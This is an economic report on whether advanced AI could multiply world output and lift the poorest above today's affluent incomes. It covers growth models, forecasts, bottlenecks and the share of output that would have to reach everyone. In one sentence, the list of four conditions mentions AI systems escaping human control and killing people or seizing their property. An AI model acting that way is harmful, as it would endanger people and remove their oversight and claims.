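# The Case for a Very Good Long-Run Outcome from Advanced AI, and Whether the Poorest Would Share in It

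## What does the optimistic case claim?

Advanced AI means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, including research, at least as well as people can. Some economists, AI developers and futurists argue that it could make the world so productive that the poorest people would live far better than affluent people do today. John Maynard Keynes made a version of this argument in 1930, and people who run AI companies now often make it in public. The argument is about what the economy could look like in the long run, once the technology has spread, rather than what happens to jobs and prices during the transition.

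In its strong form, the optimistic claim is that the worst-off people in some future could have higher real incomes than an affluent person has today, and that this would be good for them. In this report, "the floor" means the yearly income of those worst-off people, measured in today's purchasing power. "The affluent benchmark" means the income of an affluent person now, for which $100,000 a year per person is a reasonable round figure.

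### Four steps

Four things have to go right:

1. People survive the arrival of advanced AI and keep enforceable claims on wealth, such as property, pensions, shares or a right to public payments.
2. World output grows many times over.
3. Some of that output reaches everyone.
4. The wealth improves people's lives.

The conclusion fails if any one of these steps fails. AI systems that escaped human control might kill people or take what they own, and a small group in control of the machines might cancel everyone else's claims. In either case, a larger economy would not help the people who lost out. Growth is necessary because there is too little to share now. The World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality* puts world income at about €14,000 a year per person, so even an equal division would leave everyone far below the benchmark. If the third step failed, output could grow a hundredfold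 and all of the gain could go to the people who own the machines. Finally, people on $100,000 a year could still be lonely, idle or unfree, so incomes could rise as promised without producing the good outcome that was hoped for.

Confidence in the conclusion therefore can't exceed confidence in the weakest step, and will usually be a good deal lower. Someone who gives each of the four steps an illustrative 80% chance, if the earlier ones have gone well, should give the whole about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The steps also affect one another, because the more output grows, the smaller the share of it that has to reach the poorest.

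### Rich on average, rich at the bottom, or catching up

"AI will make everyone rich" can mean that average income becomes high, that the worst-off become rich, or that the worst-off gain more than anyone else. The average is the easiest of these to raise because a few enormous incomes are enough. It must be high if the worst-off are rich, but it can also be high when most people are poor. For example, if nine people have incomes of $1,000 a year and a tenth has $2 million, their average income is about $201,000, twice the affluent benchmark, even though nine of the ten are extremely poor.

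Whether the worst-off gain most is a separate question from whether they become rich. If the incomes of the poorest rise from $1,000 to $5,000 while the rich double theirs, the poorest gain most in proportion but are still poor. If the incomes of the poorest instead rise to $100,000 while those of AI company owners rise from $1 million to $1 billion, the poorest become affluent but fall further behind.

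Who "gained most" depends on whether gains are measured in percentages or dollars. According to Our World in Data's *Economic Inequality*, the incomes of the poorest tenth of humanity more than doubled between 1990 and 2026, while the income needed to enter the richest tenth rose by only about half, from $37 to $55 a day. In dollars, however, the threshold for the richest tenth rose by about $18 a day and the threshold for the poorest tenth by about $1.80.

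Over a much longer period, the poorer half of humanity has also grown richer in absolute terms while its share of world income has fallen. The World Inequality Report estimates that average income per person has risen about sixteenfold since 1800, while the poorer half's share fell from 14% in 1820 to 8% in 2025. Together, these figures imply that the poorer half has roughly nine times the income its counterpart had two centuries ago. The strong optimistic claim is about absolute living standards, so it is compatible with any amount of inequality above the floor.

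### Measuring income and inequality

These comparisons need a common unit. A dollar exchanged for local money in Malawi buys more than a dollar does in Boston, because many things cost less in Malawi. Economists correct for this with international dollars. According to Our World in Data's *Incomes across the distribution* (2026), one international dollar should buy the same quantity and quality of goods wherever and whenever someone spends it. If a basket of groceries costs $30 in the United States and the equivalent of $10 in Malawi, a Malawian with $10 can buy 30 international dollars' worth of groceries. The correction also applies over time, so if incomes and prices both triple, nobody counts as better off.

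The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of income inequality. It runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). One way to calculate it is to pick pairs of people at random, take the average gap between their incomes, and divide by twice the average income. In a country where half the people earn $10,000 and half earn $30,000, the average income is $20,000. Half of all random pairs differ by $20,000 and the rest don't differ, so the average gap is $10,000 and the Gini is 10,000/40,000, or 0.25. If everyone's income rose tenfold, the Gini would still be 0.25, even though the poorer half would now earn $100,000. The Gini therefore doesn't show how much the poorest people earn. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) classes a country as highly unequal when its Gini is above 0.40 (the Bank writes this as 40), and one person in five lives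 in such a country.

Economists also divide income by its source. The labour share goes to people for their work, and the capital share goes to the owners of productive assets such as buildings, machines and software. A bakery might have $100,000 left each year after paying for flour and power. If $60,000 goes to the bakers and $40,000 to the owner of the ovens, the labour share is 60% and the capital share is 40%. If the owner then installs a machine that bakes unaided, the capital share approaches 100%, and a baker with no stake in the business gets nothing from it, however much bread it makes. This shift matters most for poor households. The World Bank finds that nearly all of them hold a single productive asset, their own capacity to work. If machines took over most of that work, these households would probably need income from a source other than wages.

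### How far apart the two ends are

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 international dollars, or about $1,100 a year. The Bank raised the line from $2.15 in June 2025, which added 125 million people to the count without making anyone poorer (Our World in Data, *$3 a day*, 2025). In 2026, 811 million people, one in ten, are below the line. The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the 1990 figure at around 2.3 billion and attributes most of the fall to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. But the rate has not moved since 2019, and the Bank expects more people to be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today unless growth per person strengthens. People who rise above the line are still not comfortable. Some 3.7 billion people live on less than $8.30 a day, and the median person lives on $290 a month, according to Our World in Data.

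The affluent end is harder to pin down because the sources measure different things. *Household income hits record, but lower earners lose ground* (Contreras, 2026) reports that an American household at the threshold of the top tenth had about $261,300 before tax in 2025, or roughly $87,000 to $131,000 each if split between two or three people. The household figure is three times the median of $87,460 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026). Our World in Data (2024) gives figures per person, in slightly older prices, and puts the threshold of the top tenth at $7,440 a month in the United States (about $89,000 a year) and $5,490 a month in Norway (about $66,000 a year). A person on the affluent benchmark is therefore well inside Norway's top tenth and close to the threshold of America's.

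Published income thresholds for the world's top 1% differ by a factor of four. Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to donate part of their income, puts the threshold at about $62,000 a year after tax, while the World Inequality Report puts it at about $250,300 per adult. Much of the gap comes from how income is defined. According to Our World in Data, the database behind the higher figure allocates all national income to individuals, including profits that companies retain and the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, and uses tax records to include rich people whom household surveys miss. The lower figure is closer to what a person could spend, and by that measure $100,000 is well inside the top 1%.

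The affluent benchmark is about 90 times the extreme-poverty line, or somewhat less if the line is updated for inflation since 2021. The strong claim requires the worst-off to rise all the way from that line to the benchmark.

### Keynes in 1930

The British economist Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He published the essay at the start of the Great Depression to counter the gloom. He reasoned from compound growth. Capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1% a year. A four- to eightfold rise over a century needs growth of only about 1.4% to 2.1% a year. At 30% a year, the sort of rate economists call explosive, an eightfold rise would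 take about eight years.

Keynes concluded that the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly solved within a century, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. There was a world war, and the world's population roughly quadrupled, but income per person in Britain and the United States is already within the range he forecast.

Keynes's prediction about work did not come true. He suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, to share out the remaining work among people who would still want some. Full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice those hours. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, judges the prediction of an age of leisure badly wrong. Keynes's own essay contains one possible explanation. He separated absolute needs,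 which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they satisfy only by getting ahead of others, and he allowed that relative needs may be insatiable. If they are, people who work to keep up with others will not stop when they earn four times what their grandparents did.

Keynes said little about distribution. He expected "ever larger and larger classes and groups of people" to escape economic necessity, but he didn't explain who would own the capital, and his forecast covered only "progressive" countries. The forecast that came true was therefore of a rise in average income in countries that were already ahead. This rise is good evidence that steady growth can transform living standards, but it is no evidence that the transformation reaches the poorest people by itself.

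### The AI companies

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made distribution central to the argument. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, he wrote that power will shift from labour to capital as AI does more of the work, and that without a change in public policy "most people will end up worse off than they are today." He proposed taxing companies and land and distributing the proceeds. A webinar that the research organisation GovAI held with him, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, started from a scenario in which the price of many kinds of labour falls towards zero. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, seeded partly by AI companies, that would pay returns directly to American citizens. Hardly any of the 811 million people below the World Bank's poverty line are American citizens, so such a fund would do very little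 for the world's poorest.

Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, is more explicit about poor countries and less sure of the outcome. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He describes growth of 20% a year in developing countries as a "dream scenario" rather than the default, and he calls himself hopeful but not confident. He puts output per person in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 a year. Ten years of 20% growth would raise that to about $12,400 if the population stayed the same. This is around China's present level, as he says, and an eighth of the affluent benchmark of $100,000. Adjusting for purchasing power would raise the figure, but it is an average, and the worst-off live well below it. Even the average would reach $100,000 only after another decade or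 so of growth at that pace.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of "radical abundance", and in a 2025 interview with the Guardian he treated fair distribution as mainly a political question. Elon Musk comes closest to promising everyone a high minimum standard of living. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2024, he predicted that work would be optional and people would receive a "universal high income". His company Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, Optimus, that would do some of the work.

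All four men lead companies that stand to gain if customers, investors and governments believe that AI will soon do most work, which is a reason to discount their forecasts of speed and scale. The same applies to their warnings. Amodei's prediction that AI will displace half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years, reported by Fortune (2026) in January, also implies that products like his will work. Their statements about distribution deserve somewhat more credit, because a seller of AI has little to gain from telling the public that most people could lose by it. The taxes Altman proposes would also fall partly on companies like his own, although they would cost those companies nothing until a government enacted them.

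The World Bank, which does not sell AI models, makes a more modest claim. Its *World Development Report 2026* presents AI as a "rare path to greater prosperity" for developing economies at a time when development progress is at its weakest in 75 years. The report also warns these economies against wasting scarce resources on AI or becoming more dependent on a single supplier.

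## How could advanced AI multiply what the world produces?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. The world would need much faster growth to become many times richer within a few decades. Economists who think advanced AI could cause such growth usually start from the scarcity of workers. A country can use part of its income to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. AI that could do everything a worker does would remove this limit.

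### Workers that a company can build

Extra machines normally bring diminishing returns. In a workshop with ten tailors and ten sewing machines, an eleventh machine is useful as a spare, and a thirtieth only takes up space. Similarly, in a country with a fixed workforce, each added machine raises output by less than the one before, but every machine wears out and needs replacing. Eventually all the country's saving goes on replacements and growth stops, unless new technology makes the workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, attribute the developed world's sustained growth to such technology, which has improved by about 2% a year.

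If AI can do the tailors' work, a company that buys another machine also gets someone to run it. In the simplest case in Trammell and Korinek's review, machines can replace people perfectly, and output is

Y = A·K + B·L

Here Y is yearly output, K is the stock of machines (including computers and robots), L is the number of workers, and A and B are what one machine and one worker produce in a year. As the machines multiply and the number of workers stays the same, the workers' contribution becomes a negligible share of output, which leaves Y = A·K. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output. Economists call this an AK model.

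Saving alone keeps an AK economy growing. Suppose people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then grows by s·A·K − d·K a year, so its growth rate is s·A − d. This rate doesn't depend on K, the number of machines, so growth doesn't slow down as they accumulate. If people invest 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, and a machine produces its own cost in a year (A = 1), the economy grows by 15% a year.

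But this growth need not be fast. Yearly output today is worth roughly 30% of the capital stock, and with A = 0.3 the same formula gives growth of only 1%. Explosive growth requires machines that cost little relative to what they produce. It is also more likely if A improves, because the growth rate then rises from year to year. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

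In one model in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume that technology doesn't improve and that people invest in both ordinary capital and AI workers as productive as the average American. The economy grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output invested. From the price of chips and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does, they put the cost at about $15,000. At that price, investing 20% of output is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. At $50,000 per AI worker, the required rate would be about 46%. The $15,000 estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and covers only computing, so it leaves out the bodies that machines would need for physical work such as laying bricks or changing a patient's dressings.

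### AI that does research

Research raises A, the output of each machine. An idea is also cheaper to spread than a machine, because everyone can use the same idea at once.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses this property of ideas to explain ten thousand years of economic history. For most of that time, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. This loop broke around 1880 because people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth there has been roughly constant since. If AI systems could do research, higher output would again pay for more researchers, who would produce more ideas and raise output further.

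Davidson judged explosive growth plausible by 2100 but far from certain. A curve that fits his long-run data well implies infinite output by 2047, so the data are better evidence that growth can accelerate than of when it will.

Whether automated research would speed up or die down depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A widely used estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues implies that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by about a third of 1%. Suppose AI does all the research but production still needs people, so that output rises in step with technology. A 1% improvement in technology then raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more computers in research, which eventually improves technology by another third of 1%. The next round adds a ninth of 1%, and the rounds shrink until the total levels off at 1.5%. If each 1% increase in research effort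 instead improved technology by more than 1%, every round would be larger than the last and growth would keep accelerating.

Trammell and Korinek collect higher estimates for the fields that matter most to AI. The return is about 5% in semiconductors and more than 1% in software efficiency. The semiconductor figure is probably too high because it assumes that chip designers borrowed nothing from other industries. Progress may also be slower than these estimates suggest, because some experiments have to be done in sequence, however many researchers there are, and AI may need data that only a growing economy can generate.

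The case for explosive growth is stronger if machines take over production as well as research, because extra output can then go into both more machines and better technology. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, growth explodes if the improvement in technology from 1% more research and the rise in output from 1% more machines add up to more than 1%. The first is about 0.32%, so the second needs to exceed only 0.68%. The second is about a third of 1% in today's economy, and full automation would bring it close to 1%.

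*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to several sectors whose discoveries help one another. In a simple simulation, automating software research fully and other sectors by only 5% leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite. Real output can't become infinite, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the model stopped it.

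The number of AI systems doing research could also rise very quickly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort is growing by less than 5% a year and that AI's cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast. They conclude that advanced AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. They expect the greatest speed-up in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, and a smaller one in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

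### Robots that build robots

A program can copy itself in seconds, but each running copy needs a chip, a factory to make the chip, a power station to run it and a building to house it. For output to grow explosively, machines would have to make the chips, factories, power stations and buildings too. A set of robots and factories that could reproduce itself in a year would become 1,024 sets after ten years. If reproduction took five years, the same growth would take fifty. The doubling time depends on the slowest part, so robots that assemble robots in a week would not help much if a new chip factory took four years to build.

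AI can help pay for its own expansion before robots can do all the building. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how more capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing, which makes AI more capable. The same loop can run inside a single company, where revenue pays for the computing. But as long as people build the data centres, the supply of electricians and construction workers limits how fast spending can increase computing capacity.

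Self-reproducing machines could raise consumption even if people still did much of the work in services. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which machines alone make new machines, but consumer goods and services need both machines and labour. If capital accounts for a third of the value of what people consume and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by about 10% a year. This result requires machines to replace people in the consumer sector exactly as easily as the example assumes. If they are slightly poorer replacements, the need for labour eventually holds consumption back.

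### The slowest task

The main argument against explosive growth is that production consists of many tasks, and some of them will be hard to automate. Imagine an economy in which 100 people build houses. Each house takes one year of a person's time to design and one year to construct, so 50 designers and 50 builders finish 50 houses a year. AI then makes design a thousand times faster. Nearly all the designers retrain as builders, and output almost doubles, to 99.9 houses a year. Even if design took no time, output would rise only to 100. If the designers couldn't retrain, output would stay at 50. To produce 50,000 houses a year, construction would have to become a thousand times faster too.

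Design and construction are complements, since a house needs both. If they had been alternatives, like sending a message by post or by email, everybody would have switched to the cheaper one and output would have risen a thousandfold. Economists measure where an economy lies between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily production shifts towards whatever has become cheaper. The elasticity is 0 if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If it is 1 or above, no task is essential, and making a single task free is enough to make output infinite.

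The bottleneck argument builds on an observation William Baumol made in 1967. Sectors that improve quickly, such as farming, lose share of the economy to sectors that improve slowly. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* puts it.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at a set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share x of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − x))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2%. If machines became infinitely productive at half of all paid labour, which accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by about 18% with an elasticity of 0.3 and more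 than triple with an elasticity of 0.75.

These figures hold the output of all other tasks fixed, as if the designers in the housing example had never retrained. If displaced workers could move into the remaining tasks, the gains would be larger. Even with bottlenecks, gains can be very large when few tasks remain. By the same formula, infinite productivity in 95% of the economy would raise output 3.6 times with an elasticity of 0.3, and 20 times with an elasticity of 0.5. After that, growth would slow to the pace at which people get better at the last 5%.

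Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth under two assumptions. If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

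The historical figure behind the slow version is sensitive to how past automation is measured. The economists measured it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower bound for the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Defenders of explosive growth accept that bottlenecks exist but dispute how long they would last. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if tasks are automated fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the large gains have to wait until machines do the vast majority of tasks, since somebody must still decide which hypothesis a fast computer should test. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least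 30% by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how cheaply it does the easy ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises the standard models of AI progress for treating the two as the same. A program that writes code at a tenth of the previous cost is more efficient, but it removes a bottleneck only if it can also do something that previously needed a person. New tasks might keep people necessary for a while, but Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a finite set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do any new task.

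### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of AI's effect on output differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because forecasters make different assumptions about how much work AI will do. The lowest prominent estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) attributes this figure to his judgment that most of the tasks then exposed to AI were low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Both estimates cover a single decade of partial automation, so neither is evidence about an economy in which machines can do everything.

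The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2026 economic report, collects estimates of how much AI could raise GDP. They range from about 1% to 45%, usually over ten years, and all assume that AI only partly replaces human labour. For full automation, the chapter cites a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy grows by 45% every year. The chapter also argues that the lowest estimates already look wrong, because investment in AI added to American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This argument is weak because spending on data centres counts towards GDP as soon as it happens, even if they never make anyone more productive.

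Budget analysts work with much smaller numbers. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine four scenarios for the United States, all far short of explosive growth. In three of them, AI raises productivity growth in most of the private sector by half a percentage point a year, and in the fourth by a full point. Half a point would make GDP about 5% larger after ten years than it would otherwise be, and 16% larger after thirty. The economists chose these rates as illustrations and attached no probabilities to them.

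Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, show how much depends on the inputs. They run one model of the American economy with three sets of assumptions about 2030:

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI | Productivity gain on those tasks | GDP growth in 2030 | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
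| Modest | 4% | 35% | 2.4% | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 12% | 57% | 5.4% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 30% | about 120% | 15.4% | 32% higher |

The scenarios are not predictions, and the model leaves out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation. Even in the extreme case, faster discovery contributes very little to growth. Most of the 15% comes from moving existing cognitive work to AI within a few years. This gain would run out once AI did all of that work, unless robots or automated research took over as the source of growth. Erdil and Besiroglu also think rapid automation could cause explosive growth that might be temporary.

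Jones and Korinek co-wrote this paper, but Jones also worked on the simulation in which growth takes until 2075 to reach 2.5%, and Korinek on the model with a singularity in six years. Since the same economists produce such different numbers, the disagreement is less about economic theory than about how fast automation spreads and whether it ever reaches the last tasks.

Karger and colleagues found similar expectations when they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected the American economy to grow about 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with a range of 1% to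 7%. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

The economists' forecast is hard to reconcile with the growth models. The rapid scenario assumes that robots can work in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people, so labour should stop limiting production once companies have bought enough of them. Some respondents pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, and that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. That is good reason to expect a delay, but weaker reason to expect growth of 3.5% twenty years after the robots arrive. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that estimate, because it comes from applying economic models to conditions nobody has observed.

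### Evidence from 2026

The best recent evidence for automated research comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. No one can set a human research community to work on 4,000 problems at once, so this is an early example of what becomes possible when AI researchers can be copied.

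The computers that would run these researchers are multiplying too. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if the software were as capable and efficient as a brain. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months for six years. The research group Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

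In software, faster coding has not led to an equal rise in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The housing example predicts this pattern, with writing code in place of design, and reviewing, testing and finding users in place of construction. The gap is not obviously due to poor code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company where AI doubled the number of proposed code changes, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

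Neither kind of evidence settles the argument. Mathematics is close to the best case for AI, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. The proofs are a reason to give the survey's rapid scenario a probability above 14%, but the economists who forecast 3.5% growth were already told to assume AI that capable. The software study measured partial automation, with people still in charge of releases, so it can't show what would happen if AI also took over reviewing and testing.

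### Energy, land, materials and regulation

Even machines that could do every task would need energy. Humanity uses less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface, according to Trammell and Korinek. Capturing 1% of that sunlight would therefore supply about 50 times today's use. If energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, the world would reach that level in 15 years and would need all the sunlight after 33. At 2% a year, 1% of the sunlight would be enough for nearly 200 years. The available energy could therefore support a world many times richer, but explosive growth could last only a few decades on Earth unless each unit of output came to need much less energy.

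The time it takes to build things is a more immediate limit. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues pointed to shortages of energy and chips, and to the years needed to build power plants, data centres and robot factories, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

The effect of scarce land depends on whether machines can partly make up for it, as tall buildings and higher crop yields do now. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land always receives 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year. Full automation would then raise annual growth from about 1.5% to 20%. If machines became useless without more land, output would eventually stall, and nearly all income would go to landowners. Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit is close, because natural resources now receive less than 5% of income and their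 share is not clearly rising. Today's share is weaker evidence about an economy a hundred times larger, which would put far more pressure on the same land. They are less worried about the rare-earth metals in electronics, which occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so the main requirement is enough energy to mine and refine them.

Regulation could slow growth well before any physical limit did. MacAskill and Moorhouse recount that in 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies had announced the final trial results. AI that designed vaccines a hundred times faster would not have shortened that delay. Governments could also restrict AI itself. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could prevent explosive growth, but only if countries cooperated for a long time, because each would have a strong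 incentive to stop cooperating and the cost of training AI keeps falling. Their argument applies best to bans on developing AI. Building permits, professional licences and safety trials already slow particular industries without any international agreement, and where tasks are complements, delays in a few essential industries can slow the others.

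## How much would have to reach the poorest to make them richer than today's affluent?

If this year's world output were divided equally, each person would get about $26,800. Output would have to grow almost fourfold before an equal split gave everyone $100,000. As the economy grows beyond that, the poorest need a smaller share of output to reach $100,000.

### Equal payments

Suppose that some institution pays a share s of world output in equal amounts to all N people on Earth. Y is what the world produces in a year now, and the growth factor G is how many times larger output has become, after allowing for inflation. The floor is then

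floor = s · G · Y / N

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $222.8 trillion for 2026, adjusted for price differences between countries. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations' projection of 8.3 billion people for mid-2026. That makes output per person $26,800. This is well above the World Inequality Report's average income of €14,000, partly because it is in dollars and partly because output includes the replacement of worn-out machines and buildings, which does not count as income.

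To reach a floor of $100,000, s times G has to be about 3.7:

| Growth factor | Output per person | Share needed for a $100,000 floor | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | $100,000 | 100% | 66 | 14 | 5 |
| 10 | $268,000 | 37% | 116 | 24 | 9 |
| 100 | $2.7 million | 3.7% | 233 | 48 | 18 |
| 1,000 | $27 million | 0.37% | 349 | 72 | 26 |

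In a world ten times richer, the payments would take 37% of output, slightly more than governments in rich countries typically collect in taxes. In a world a thousand times richer, they would take 0.37%, about half of the 0.7% of national income that the United Nations asks rich countries to give in aid. The owners of the machines could then keep more than 99% of output, and the poorest person would still be affluent by today's standards. Whether output could grow that much depends mainly on how soon machines can do the last few essential tasks.

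The first rows of the table are optimistic because an economy can't pay out everything it produces. In the simple machine economy described earlier, a machine produces output worth its own cost in a year and 5% of machines wear out each year, so growing by 30% a year requires reinvesting 35% of output. At a growth factor of 10, the payments would take more than half of the remaining output, unless the recipients reinvested some of the money.

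The answer also depends on how one measures world output. At market exchange rates the IMF figure is only $126.3 trillion, because a haircut in Malawi is counted at its low local price. The required shares are then 66%, 6.6% and 0.66%. The higher output figure better reflects what people can consume today. But haircuts are cheap in Malawi largely because barbers there are poor, so some of those low prices would rise if poverty ended, unless machines cut hair just as cheaply.

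Population matters less. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the current total slightly lower, at 8.2 billion, and projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. At that peak, the shares would be about 28% higher than in the table. For example, if output had grown a hundredfold, the share would be 4.8% instead of 3.7%.

### If all incomes grew at the same rate

Growth alone could also lift the poorest to the benchmark if their incomes rose as fast as everyone else's. Someone on the extreme-poverty line of $3 a day has $1,095 a year and would need about 91 times as much to reach $100,000. That would take 228 years at 2% annual growth, 47 years at 10% and 17 years at 30%. The line is set in 2021 prices, and American prices have risen by more than a fifth since then, so the true multiple is closer to 75. This shortens the time by about ten years at 2% growth and by less than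 one year at 30%. The median person in the world lives on $290 a month and would need only 29 times as much.

History suggests that equal growth is a generous assumption. Over the past two centuries, average income rose about sixteenfold while the income of the poorer half rose about ninefold, an annual growth rate roughly four fifths of the average. If the poorest lagged similarly in future, the average would have to rise about 290-fold before they reached the benchmark, which would take 285 years at 2% a year. They could fall much further behind if machines took over the work most of them live on.

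A small dividend, meaning a regular equal payment to everyone, would shorten the wait. Suppose all incomes grow at the same rate and a 5% levy on them pays for the dividend. Today it would be about $1,340 a year, which would more than double the income of someone on the poverty line. The growth needed to reach the benchmark would fall from 91-fold to about 42-fold. That would save nearly 40 years if the economy grew by 2% a year but only three years at 30%, so modest sharing helps the poorest most when growth is slow. These figures are rough because they mix output per person with the narrower measure in Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* (2026), which is what households earn or consume.

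### Cheaper goods

Growth can also reach people through prices. If a new machine halves the cost of making shoes, the first company to own one can charge the old price and keep the difference. Once its rivals have the machine too, they can undercut one another until the price is close to the new cost. Everyone who buys shoes then gains, including people who own no shares in a shoe company.

Artificial light is the classic example. The economist Nordhaus chose it in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1996) because people want the same thing from a candle as from a light bulb, so the price of a unit of light can be compared across centuries. AIER, an American free-market institute, cites his estimate that lighting became 900 times more efficient between 1800 and 1992, an improvement of about 3.6% a year. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* has a newer British series,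 which prices light by the million lumen-hours, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives off in eight months of evenings. That amount cost about £34,000 in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, in the prices of the year 2000. Whatever profits candle makers, gas companies and bulb manufacturers made, nearly all of that saving went to the people who bought light.

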